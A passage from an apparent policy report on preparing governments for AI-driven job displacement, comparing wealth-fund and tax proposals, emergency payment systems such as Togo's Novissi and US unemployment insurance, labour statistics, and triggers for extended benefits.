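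A wealth fund of AI shares has the opposite profile. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public stakes in AI companies as insurance, because returns would be modest if AI stalled and high if it transformed the economy. This works if a stall is harmless, but if AI shares crash and bring on a recession, the fund loses value just as people lose their jobs. Futurism makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed fund, saying it would tie public welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. A government that wants protection against both an AI transformation and a crash needs low debt or safe assets as well as shares.

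### The AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Horizon Fund. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that new taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies would finance it. Congress would advance $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The money would support paid routes into jobs that depend on human contact, help for small businesses, and unemployment benefits worth at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

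Suppose a laid-off worker earned $1,000 a week and would get $450 in benefits under current rules. The higher rate adds $300 a week, or $7,800 over 26 weeks. If the whole $30 billion went to these increases, it would cover about 3.8 million people, fewer than are unemployed today. The fund would depend on its taxes almost immediately, and Kelly's office had no public estimate of what they would raise.

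In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's Senate office, former White House digital officer Jason Goldman praises the bill for protecting workers "before the disruption hits". This is a fair argument for early spending, but the bill spends money as it comes in, so it builds up little that a government could use later. If AI profits collapsed, the bill's revenue would shrink too, but the government would still legally owe the higher benefits.

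Taxing excess profits is attractive in principle, because a tax on profits beyond what a company needs to justify investing should not discourage investment. But Korinek and Lockwood point out that high profits may also be the reward for a risky bet. If ten ventures cost 1 each, and nine fail while one returns 12, together they earn a profit of 2. A 50% tax on the winner's profit of 11 takes 5.5, so investors in all ten would lose money. The investment stays worthwhile only if the government also refunds half of the losers' losses, which few politicians would want to defend.

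*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax the tokens AI models process. If AI causes mass unemployment, the money would fund jobs in fields such as housing construction, child care and elder care. Because the jobs depend on mass unemployment, this design is closer to an option than Kelly's.

### Public stakes in AI companies

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* counts 100 major wealth funds in 67 countries, which together hold more than $15 trillion. Alaska's fund, worth over $89 billion, paid every resident $1,000 in 2025. Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun planning AI-focused funds, according to Fortune (2026).

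In 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would buy shares in AI companies and other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the proposal does not specify where the initial money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

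Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* has since reported that OpenAI discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its own shares, which could supply the fund. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put the company's value at $850 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would get about $6 a year.

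Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested a much larger scheme, in which companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. At that rate, compounded, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years, 40% after twenty and half after about 27.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the shares of the largest AI companies to create a sovereign wealth fund. The fund is expected to be worth $7 trillion, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would pay out 5% of its value a year, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American if all of it were paid in cash.

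Korinek and Lockwood's analysis helps explain the main economic objection to the Sanders tax. A one-time tax on existing wealth does little harm to investment if investors did not expect it and do not expect another. But the Sanders tax would also apply to each new AI company once its annual sales reached $200 million. Someone who put $100 into a young company, hoping for a stake worth $150, would expect to keep only $75 after the tax. Many such investors would stay away or invest abroad.

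Ownership would also complicate regulation. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict even for a small stake. If a safety ruling cut AI share prices by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's dividend would fall by about $100. Sanders wants public ownership partly so that the public can slow AI down, and voters might accept the loss, but officials would still face pressure to protect the dividend.

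### Why accounts have to start early

Anthropic's universal capital accounts would give each person their own fund. The US government has already created accounts with a $1,000 deposit for children born between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic would make them permanent and extend them to young adults, then to workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move house, and part of the funding could come from shares in AI companies.

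If an account grows by 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,276 after five years and $2,653 after twenty. Those periods roughly match the range of forecasts for AI. The account would hold roughly the smaller sum if AI displaces office workers around 2030, and the larger if this happens around 2050, when the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to outperform professionals.

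For someone earning $50,000 a year, $1,276 replaces about nine days' pay and $2,653 about nineteen. Replacing half of that salary from a 5% return would take $500,000, or a deposit of about $188,000 twenty years earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts cannot compensate for job losses that happen soon.

A government that borrows the $1,000 at 2% above inflation owes $1,486 after twenty years, so the net gain is $1,167 if shares do as well as hoped. Giving $1,000 to each of roughly 210 million working-age adults would cost $210 billion, all of it borrowed while the government runs a deficit. This would use up some of the room to borrow that it would need in a faster crisis. The strongest justification for the accounts is that people would own assets likely to rise in value if AI does very well, which most low-paid workers do not own now.

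### Options and commitments

| Proposal | When the money goes out | Option or commitment? | If AI shares and profits collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | From the start | Commitment | Tax revenue falls while claims rise |
| House token-tax bill | If AI causes mass unemployment | Closest to an option | Less AI use would mean less revenue |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not settled | Undecided | The fund loses value |
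| Sanders's wealth fund | 5% of its value every year | Commitment | The yearly payment falls |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | When holders retrain, move or retire | Commitment for the government, option for the holder | Depends on what the accounts hold |

Congress could make Kelly's fund more like an option by collecting the taxes now and holding back most of the spending until displacement appeared. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Kelly's Senate office, 2026) describes a "dedicated federal trust fund". Federal trust funds normally hold Treasury bonds, so the government lends the money to itself and borrows less from everyone else. Saving in such a fund is therefore much the same as paying down debt, except that the trust fund label makes it legally harder for a later Congress to spend the money on something else.

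In an emergency, a government can use a fund it set aside for another purpose. Ireland set up a reserve in 2001 to help pay for pensions from 2025. After its banks failed, ministers directed the reserve to put about €20 billion into two of them. Future pensioners lost much of their fund, but the government had money to use when lenders were becoming unwilling to lend to it.

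## Is it worth building data and payment systems in advance?

A government with money in reserve still has to find the people who need it and get a payment to them. It needs a way to check identity, a registry (a list of households or workers with their estimated incomes), and accounts that can receive the money. It also needs statistics on who is losing work and why. The evidence is much better for payment systems than for statistics, because Covid-19 tested payment systems almost everywhere at once.

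### Covid-19 payments around the world

Countries that could check applicants against existing databases reached an average of 51% of their population with emergency payments, compared with 16% for countries that could not, according to the World Bank's *COVID-19 crisis showed future G2P payments should be digital*. Thailand asked online applicants for little more than a national ID number, checked it against several databases, and quickly approved more than half of the working-age population. The Philippines had an out-of-date registry and an unfinished ID system, so local officials collected details from 18 million households. Payments were late, and at least 5% of the records were duplicates.

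Gentilini (2022), in *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times*, measured the days between a government's announcement and its first payment. Existing programmes took 18 days on average and new ones took 31. Programmes that chose recipients from a social registry took 11 days, while those that enrolled everyone from scratch took 36. The sample is small, with only four existing programmes and five that used a registry. Later recipients may also wait much longer than the first. In Peru, households already on the registry began receiving money in May 2020, while people who had to register got their first payment in August.

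Registries cover about a fifth of the population on average, mostly poor households. The pandemic also hit middle-income people who had never received government help, so a good registry was not enough to reach everyone who needed support. Morocco and El Salvador reached a large share of their people with limited registries, so a good one was not always necessary either. AI displacement would probably make the gap in coverage worse, because few laid-off accountants would be on a list of poor households. Tax and payroll records would be much more useful for finding them.

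### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo had no social registry in 2020, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. In April the government launched Novissi, which sent about $10 every two weeks to people's mobile phones. People also applied by phone, and officials checked them against a voter roll they had updated in late 2019. The roll happened to list occupations, so the government could pick out informal workers around the capital, Lomé, many of whom had lost their income in the lockdown.

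The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, but it could afford to pay only 29% of people in the 100 poorest cantons (cantons are Togo's smallest districts). In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they developed for choosing recipients. They estimated each canton's wealth from satellite images. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, matched the answers to their phone records, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use alone.

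To test the model, they compared its choices with other ways of picking the same number of people. The table gives the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have reached.

| Way of choosing recipients | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| People in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 39% | 45% |
| People in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
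| People in the poorest occupations | 41% | 52% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 63% |
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |

A proxy means test estimates what a household consumes from facts such as the assets it owns. It needs a recent and complete registry, which Togo did not have. In the countryside, the phone model beat every method the government could have used, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. Nationally, it did slightly worse than paying farm workers. The gap between 50% and 63% roughly measures how much a registry would have helped. It is probably an overestimate, because a real means test becomes less accurate as its data age.

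The phone model also went out of date quickly. Its precision fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, which removed most of its advantage over targeting by district. A government that wanted to keep such a model ready to use would have to repeat the survey regularly. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* adds that phone payments would miss the roughly 15% of households without a mobile phone, and that older methods may do better when there is more time and data.

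Novissi is a good example of improvisation, but it relied on a recent voter roll and a working mobile-money network. The government had paid for the roll to run elections. Like the research network behind Britain's RECOVERY trial, the roll was useful in the emergency partly because there was already another need for it.

### American unemployment insurance in 2020

The United States had far more money and data than Togo. Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits, covering the self-employed for the first time, and giving 13 more weeks to people who had used up their benefits. The US Labor Department's inspector general (2021) found that states took an average of 25 days to make the first $600 payment, 38 days to pay the first self-employed claimant, and 50 days to start paying for the extra weeks. The quickest state needed 3 days for one of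 these programmes and the slowest 111. Claims had risen tenfold within three weeks.

Old computers also limited what Congress could choose. Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2026) that many policymakers wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost pay. States would have needed too long to reprogram their systems, so Congress added $600 a week to everyone's benefits. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week and qualified for $450 in benefits received $1,050, and most claimants received more in benefits than they had earned at work. Senator Kelly's bill, which would pay at least 75% of lost wages, would require the kind of calculation that Congress avoided in 2020.

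Payment errors rose along with the delays. The Labor Department estimated that improper payments increased from 9.2% of benefits in fiscal year 2020 to 18.9%, or $78.1 billion, in fiscal year 2021, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). The inspector general found that 40% of states had skipped required cross-checks, such as comparing claimants with employers' reports of new hires. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) put fraud over the whole pandemic at $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all benefits. The Labor Department thinks this estimate is too high. By May 2023, states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds and recovered $6.8 billion.

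### Did the systems make the difference?

Rich and well-run countries tend to have good databases, but they might have paid people quickly without them. The World Bank's 35-point gap in coverage shrinks to about 26 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 to 41, after adjusting for income per head, region and the depth of the 2020 slump. That is still large, but such adjustments cannot fully account for a government's competence or how much it wanted to help.

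Comparing programmes within one country removes some of these differences. The CARES Act also sent most adults a payment of up to $1,200. The Internal Revenue Service already held tax returns and many people's bank details, and it made about 130 million of these payments within six weeks. State unemployment offices, working under the same law from the same date, had a harder task because they had to verify that each claimant had lost work. The tax records also missed many people too poor to file a return. Even so, much of the difference in speed probably comes from the tax agency's database.

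Navarrete's study provides the best causal evidence. It compares states whose benefit systems still ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, with the 22 states that had replaced it. The share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. Spending on credit and debit cards fell by 2.8 points more. Navarrete calculates that the old systems cost the economy at least $40 billion in 2020.

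The usual worry about well-run states is weaker here, because generous states were no more likely to have modern systems. For example, Florida had replaced COBOL and paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, while New Jersey still used it and paid up to $713 a week for 26 weeks. But the COBOL states leaned Democratic, and people there were more cautious about the virus, which would also have reduced spending. Navarrete adjusts for this using the Republican share of the 2016 vote, an imperfect measure of caution.

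Two findings in the study are reasons not to expect too much from new software. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late claims than the others, so the old systems were adequate until claims surged and the rules changed. The 2.1-point difference is also modest. States with modern systems paid many people late too, because they were short of staff and had to interpret new federal rules.

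### What upgrades cost and how they fail

Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023) reports that six states replacing their systems expected to spend $35–85 million each over two to seven years. In June 2023, 34 of the 53 states and territories still used old technology for benefits, taxes or both. If all 34 spent that much, the total would be $1.2–2.9 billion, a small fraction of even the lowest estimate of pandemic fraud.

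The price is for projects that work, and many have not. In the 2010s, the states' shared technology support centre counted only about a quarter of these projects as successes. States abandoned more than a third, and the rest ran late, went over budget or lacked important features. Pennsylvania dropped its contractor in 2013, when its project was more than three years late and about $60 million over budget. Florida finished its new system that year for more than $70 million, but the website crashed repeatedly in spring 2020. GAO's July 2023 report on state systems lists the reasons officials gave, including too few staff, a lack of expertise and trouble with contracts.

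If each attempt has an even chance of failing and states keep trying until one works, they would pay for two attempts per system on average. Replacing all 34 systems at the top price would then cost about $5.8 billion. Given Navarrete's estimate of $40 billion in lost GDP, that is worthwhile if the chance of another shock like 2020 during the systems' lifetime is above about 15%. But lost GDP is not the same as lost welfare, and a displacement shock might bring fewer claims than in 2020. If the benefit were only a quarter as large, the chance would have to be above about 58%.

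Better systems would also save money in ordinary years. Before the pandemic, states paid a little under $30 billion a year in regular unemployment benefits, with an error rate of around 9%. A system that prevented one error in ten would therefore save about $250 million a year, which over ten years roughly matches the cost of replacing all the systems once. Some of this saving is only a transfer from claimants to the state, though, as when a claimant forgot to report a week's wages.

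Federal support has been unsteady. Congress authorised $2 billion to improve the systems but took back half in 2023, and the Labor Department cancelled about $400 million of the remaining grants in 2025. In December 2024 the department published standards for state systems, but states do not have to follow them, and GAO was still waiting for the department to measure states' performance against them. In April 2026 officials told GAO that they were reviewing the department's 2024 plan to fit the new administration's priorities. Gentilini recommends that governments routinely stress-test their benefit systems. A state could, for example, send its computers ten times the normal number of claims for a day. Such tests would cost much less than a new system and might identify which states need one.

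### Who gets shut out

Databases that speed up payments can also block them. The Beeck Center's *Unemployment Insurance Technology Pain Points Across Three States* describes workers in Washington State who could not prove their identity online. Some submitted a driving licence several times, but the software rejected it each time and they could not continue their claims. In India, a survey on emergency payments, which went to more than 200 million accounts, found that women who could not read and had no smartphone at home had at most a 4% chance of using digital payments.

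Stricter checks stop more fraud but also reject more honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are fraudsters. A check that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly rejects 4% of honest applicants would stop 45 fraudsters, but it would also turn away 38 honest people who have lost their jobs. Identity theft was a main cause of improper payments in the pandemic, so states have good reason to check. They could limit the harm by paying for staff to verify people in person and by keeping an appeal process that works during a surge in claims. Privacy International's *A year into the pandemic, welfare “innovation” continues to penalise the poor* argues that anyone refused help should have a right to an accessible appeal.

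Privacy risks grow with the usefulness of the data. Phone records of the kind Togo used can reveal whom people call and when, and a national registry that links identity, income and bank accounts would be valuable to thieves and to a government looking for its critics. These risks persist whether or not a crisis comes, so they should be weighed against the benefits of building early. Tax and payroll agencies already hold most of the data needed to support displaced office workers, so governments can avoid some of the risk by letting the benefits agency ask them a narrow question, such as whether someone's wages stopped in March, instead of copying everything into a new database.

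### What official statistics miss

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, has no question about whether AI took over a person's work. A supplement every two years records why people lost a job, but only in categories such as a closed plant or an abolished position. An employee whose tasks went to AI and one whose department closed in a merger might both report an abolished position.

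The Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI in a separate survey every two weeks since September 2023. A shop that drafts emails with a chatbot and an insurer that has automated its claims department both count as users. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services, and the reported rate rose from about a tenth of firms to more than a sixth. The new question is better, but figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

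Small occupations are hard to track with household surveys. Suppose a monthly survey reaches 50,000 workers and an occupation employs 400,000 of the country's 160 million. The survey would include about 125 of them. At 4% unemployment, five of those would be unemployed, and if the rate doubled, ten would be. Random variation alone could easily produce a change of that size. Pooling three months gives 15 people against 30, which is just about enough to distinguish. The real survey interviews the same households for four months in a row, so each extra month adds less information and detecting the change takes longer.

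A new survey takes even longer to become useful. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began its survey of job openings and layoffs in December 2000 and first published the results in 2002. Statisticians need at least three years of data to separate a real change from the usual seasonal pattern. A survey that starts in 2027 would have barely three years of data by the start of 2030, when unemployment is already very high in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Adding questions to an existing survey is faster because the sample and staff are already in place.

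Existing surveys are also getting weaker. About nine in ten households answered the Current Population Survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did by 2025. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because nobody interviewed households during the government shutdown.

### Proposals for better data

Anthropic wants more funding for statistical agencies, regular surveys about AI, and reporting requirements for AI companies and the firms that use their products. It cites *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by the American Economic Association's committee on economic statistics, and also proposes a small government unit to track AI sector by sector and test the institutions that would have to absorb a shock. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls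 for frequent data on AI use, better tracking of people who change jobs, and closer study of vulnerable groups. The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* (2025) describes similar proposals from the institute's president, Mike Horrigan, who once ran US employment and unemployment statistics. Horrigan wants an up-to-date map of the tasks and skills each occupation involves.

These proposals overlap a great deal, which is mildly encouraging, though people who produce or use statistics have an interest in more being collected. The proposals differ in how much companies would have to do. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025, would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or not replaced because of AI.

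Employers may not know whether AI contributed to a layoff, or may not want to say. New York State added a question about AI and automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and hardly any employer said yes in the first year, though companies were blaming AI for job cuts in statements to investors during the same period. A quarterly report would probably have the same problem unless it asked for facts an auditor can check, such as a department's headcount and AI spending.

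To calculate unemployment benefits, states already collect a quarterly report from almost every employer listing each worker's wages. Few states require employers to include each worker's occupation. If all of them did, officials could see within months whether, say, paralegals were losing work and what they earned in their next job, without asking anyone to guess the cause. Employers would have to change their payroll software, and the figures would still arrive a few months late.

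### What company data can add

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks AI use across occupations and industries using records of how people use Claude. It can follow changes much faster than a survey, and no government agency has anything like it. Anthropic admits that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story".

One limit of the index is that the mix of users changes. If 40 of every 100 conversations are about programming, and the company then adds another 100 about writing, programming's share falls to 20% even though programmers are using Claude exactly as before. A larger problem for labour policy is that the index records tasks, not jobs. A rise in legal drafting could mean that lawyers are getting more done or that a firm has stopped hiring junior staff. Anthropic also decides what to publish and when, and could stop publishing.

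Payroll companies have direct records of employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of this, and ADP's clients are not representative of all employers. But the records are detailed enough to show a change that would be hard to detect in the household survey. Governments could buy such data regularly and check them against official figures, which would give them early evidence of changes in employment without making them dependent on one supplier.

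### No-regret, option or both?

Statistics cost little compared with the decisions that depend on them. In the invented displacement example, late evidence wiped out the gain from preparing, so timely evidence would be worth up to $14 billion at a 40% chance of displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics costs about $0.7 billion a year, so doubling its budget for five years would cost about $3.5 billion. The benefit disappears if a government would ignore the figures or if officials have not agreed in advance which ones should prompt a response.

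Repairing the household survey is close to no-regret, because central banks, employers and budget officials will use it however AI develops. Adding occupations to the wage records is also close to no-regret if it costs employers little. A new survey or reporting duty devoted to AI is more of an option-preserving policy, because it could measure very little if AI spreads slowly. Even then, a reliable finding that AI was not displacing people would save money on unnecessary programmes.

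Faster weekly claims are a weak reason to replace benefit computers, because the old systems handled ordinary weeks adequately. Most of the gain comes during surges and sudden rule changes, and a failed project would not deliver it. Replacement is therefore mainly a way to preserve options, and it is low-regret for a state that can manage the project. States with a poor record on such projects might do better to begin with the stress test, extra staff on call for surges, and a tested way to change benefit amounts on their existing system.

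## What should trigger the move from preparing to acting?

A government can have the law, the money and a tested payment system and still start paying too late. In the earlier displacement example, a prepared programme averts $160 billion of harm at a cost of $100 billion. Suppose each month of delay reduces the harm averted by $10 billion. After four months, the prepared programme averts no more harm than an improvised one, and after six, it averts only as much as it costs. If the programme never starts, the money spent preparing it is wasted.

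A poor trigger therefore makes the whole system less reliable. At a 40% chance of displacement, preparing beat improvising only if the programme launched when needed more than 62.5% of the time. If the computers work 80% of the time and the trigger fires promptly in 75% of cases, the programme launches when needed only 60% of the time, so preparing does worse than improvising.

### Fifty years of Extended Benefits

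The US Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, is the longest-running test of an automatic trigger. It adds 13 or sometimes 20 weeks of unemployment benefits to the 26 that most states pay. The federal government and the state normally split the cost.

Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are collecting benefits. The extra weeks begin when that rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can add a second trigger, which starts the extra weeks when the ordinary unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in one of the two previous years. Most states have not adopted this second trigger permanently, probably because they would have to pay half of the extra benefits.

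The insured unemployment rate misses unemployed people who don't collect benefits. In Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia, fewer than 13% of unemployed people received benefits in 2023, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* from NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights. At that share, unemployment would have to reach about 38% before 5% of the labour force was collecting benefits. More people claim in a recession, but even if 40% of unemployed people collected benefits, unemployment would have to reach 12.5%. The rate also leaves out people who have moved on to extended benefits, so it can fall as people stay out of work longer.

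The comparison with earlier years can end the help too soon. Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate rises from 3% to 5.5% and stays there. In the first year the rate is almost double its old level, so the extra weeks of benefits begin. By the third year it is no higher than in the previous two, so the extra weeks stop, although just as many people are out of work. Similarly, after the 2008 financial crisis, almost every state had dropped out of the programme by the end of 2012, when national unemployment was still close to 8%. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the same rule would withdraw support just as it became clear that the change was lasting.

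In 1981 Congress made the triggers for extended unemployment benefits harder to reach. It raised the threshold for the insured unemployment rate from 4% to 5% and abolished a national trigger that had covered every state at once. Congress has passed temporary extensions of unemployment benefits seven times since 1970.

| Recession began | Congress passed an extension | Months later |
|---|---|---|
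| December 1969 | December 1971 | 24 |
| November 1973 | December 1974 | 13 |
| July 1981 | September 1982 | 14 |
| July 1990 | November 1991 | 16 |
| March 2001 | March 2002 | 12 |
| December 2007 | June 2008 | 6 |
| February 2020 | March 2020 | 1 |

Some of this delay did little harm, because workers need extra weeks of benefits only once their regular ones run out. But the 1991 law came eight months after the recession had ended. Temporary laws can also lapse, as the 2008 extension did for about seven weeks in the summer of 2010, while Congress argued over renewing it and unemployment was above 9%.

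In *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (2019), the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and John Coglianese proposed that the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits, which would remove the states' reason to avoid a sensitive trigger. They also proposed reforming the triggers, offering more weeks of benefits in severe recessions, and making more people eligible for regular benefits. Anthropic cites their paper in support of automatic extensions.

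The usual objection is that longer benefits keep people out of work. The same economists and Loukas Karabarbounis tested this using mistakes in the data. States qualified for extra weeks based on unemployment rates that statisticians later revised, so two states with the same true rate could get different numbers of weeks. The economists estimated that the extensions after 2008, from 26 weeks to as many as 99, raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Extending benefits too early therefore does fairly little harm, at least when jobs are scarce.

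### What the current proposals would start, and when

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft bill in October 2026 that would rebuild Extended Benefits. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the bill as preparation for job losses from AI. The bill includes "Transition Wages" for people who lose their jobs to AI and retrain, and a jobseeker's allowance for people not covered by ordinary benefits, such as gig workers.

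Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would allow 52 weeks of benefits once unemployment reaches 8.5%. News reports, including CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), describe this as doubling the current 26 weeks. But in the 2025 bill that Wyden built on, the 52 weeks were added to the regular 26, for a total of 78.

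The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) describes the steps in that earlier bill. A state would get 13 extra weeks of benefits at 5.5% unemployment, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. The first 13 weeks would also begin in every state if the national rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. The federal government would pay the full cost, and the bill would drop the comparison with the previous two years.

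Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, Wyden would have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, states would have until January 2028 to meet its new standards for regular benefits, according to the draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026).

Anthropic groups its proposed measures into three tiers, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above "historical peaks". It wants most of the measures in the 5% tier to begin now. The higher tiers are more like planning stages than automatic triggers, since Anthropic expects governments to judge at each one whether they need the next.

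OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes that cash, training and wage insurance expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", but it gives no figures for those thresholds. Someone would also have to decide how much of the disruption AI caused, which neither Anthropic's tiers nor the 2025 bill's steps require.

The table applies the thresholds to Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030. The last column assumes that in the extreme scenario, unemployment stays at 4% until the start of 2028 and then rises steadily to 12% over two years. It allows two months for averaging and publishing the figures.

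| Trigger | Modest (3.9%) | Substantial (4.6%) | Extreme (11.9%) | Months until it fires in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rate up half a point in a year (2025 bill) | No | Only if the rise is sudden | Yes | 3–4 |
| 5.5% (2025 bill, 13 weeks) | No | No | Yes | 6–7 |
| 6.5% (optional trigger in current law) | No | No | Yes | 9–10 |
| 8.5% (Wyden, 52 weeks) | No | No | Yes | 15–16 |
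| About 10% (Anthropic's second tier) | No | No | Yes | 20 |
| Above historical peaks (Anthropic's third tier) | No | No | Unclear | 22 or never |

Anthropic describes the tier in the last row as unemployment at levels "never before sustained". That threshold is unclear because US unemployment peaked at about 25% in 1933, 10.8% in 1982 and 14.8% in April 2020. The word "sustained" suggests that the brief 2020 peak should not count, but a law would need a specific number.

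People who lost their jobs in the first month of the climb would use up 26 weeks of benefits at about the time the 5.5% step began. If the extra weeks started only at 10%, they would wait about 13 more months. In states like Florida and North Carolina, which paid at most 12 weeks in 2023, benefits would run out before almost every trigger in the table was reached. For workers in those states, the 26-week minimum in Wyden's bill may matter more than any trigger.

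In the substantial scenario, nearly all the triggers stay off. Unemployment is 0.8 percentage points higher than it would be without AI, which means roughly 1.3 million more people out of work, and the economy is 8.3% larger. None of those people would get extra weeks of benefits. The jobseeker's allowance would help some of them, because the 2025 version pays $250 a week for 26 weeks whatever the unemployment rate.

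### What the unemployment rate misses

The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. In a labour force of 170 million, 6.8 million unemployed people make a rate of 4%. If another four million people lose their jobs and all of them keep looking, the rate rises to 6.4%. If half of them stop looking or retire early, it rises to only 5.2%, and the 5.5% trigger stays off even though just as many people have lost their jobs.

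The rate also misses people who keep their jobs but lose pay, hours or security. In the flexible-wage version of the extreme scenario, where pay falls steeply but unemployment does not rise, no trigger in the table would fire. So far, milder effects of this kind may be more common than job losses. The Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) finds that AI is currently changing the nature of jobs more than eliminating them.

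Losses in particular occupations can be hard to see in national figures. Cognitive workers make up about 62% of the workforce. If unemployment among other workers stayed near 5%, the overall rate would reach 8.5% only when about 10.5% of cognitive workers were unemployed. A separate trigger set at 8.5% unemployment among cognitive workers would fire earlier, when the overall rate was about 7.3%. The earlier warning would be useful, but officials would have to classify every claimant by occupation, and the monthly household survey is too small to measure unemployment well in narrow groups.

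### Would other indicators work better?

The participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, falls when people give up looking. It also falls as the population ages, so a trigger would need to use the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 instead.

Average wages can mislead because the mix of workers changes. In April 2020 average hourly pay in the US jumped because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs. AI could lower the average by displacing better-paid workers. If five people earn $50 an hour and five earn $20, the average is $35. If three of the better-paid workers are laid off, it falls to about $29, although everyone still employed earns the same as before. A trigger should therefore follow the pay of the same people over time. State wage records make this possible, with a delay of a few months.

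Labour's share of income has fallen for most of the past four decades, so it is too slow and ambiguous a signal for starting a benefit. It is more useful for deciding whether to change the tax system.

The job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month, is a better guide to who needs longer benefits. When the labour market is steady, unemployment is approximately

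u = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and f is the job-finding rate. With s at 1% and f at 24%, unemployment is 4%. It rises to 5.9% if job losses increase to 1.5% a month, and also if job losses stay at 1% and the job-finding rate falls to 16%. In the first case, about 19% of people who become unemployed are still out of work after six months (0.76⁶). In the second, about 35% are (0.84⁶). Extra weeks of benefits are much more useful in the second case, but a trigger that uses only the unemployment rate would treat the two cases alike.

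The job-finding rate comes from the same household survey and is noisy, especially for small states. States could instead use the share of claimants who run out of benefits, which they already know, but that share depends on each state's rules. It was 55% in Florida and North Carolina in 2023, largely because benefits there ended after 12 weeks. The shares would be comparable across states only if every state paid benefits for the same number of weeks.

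### Capability tests

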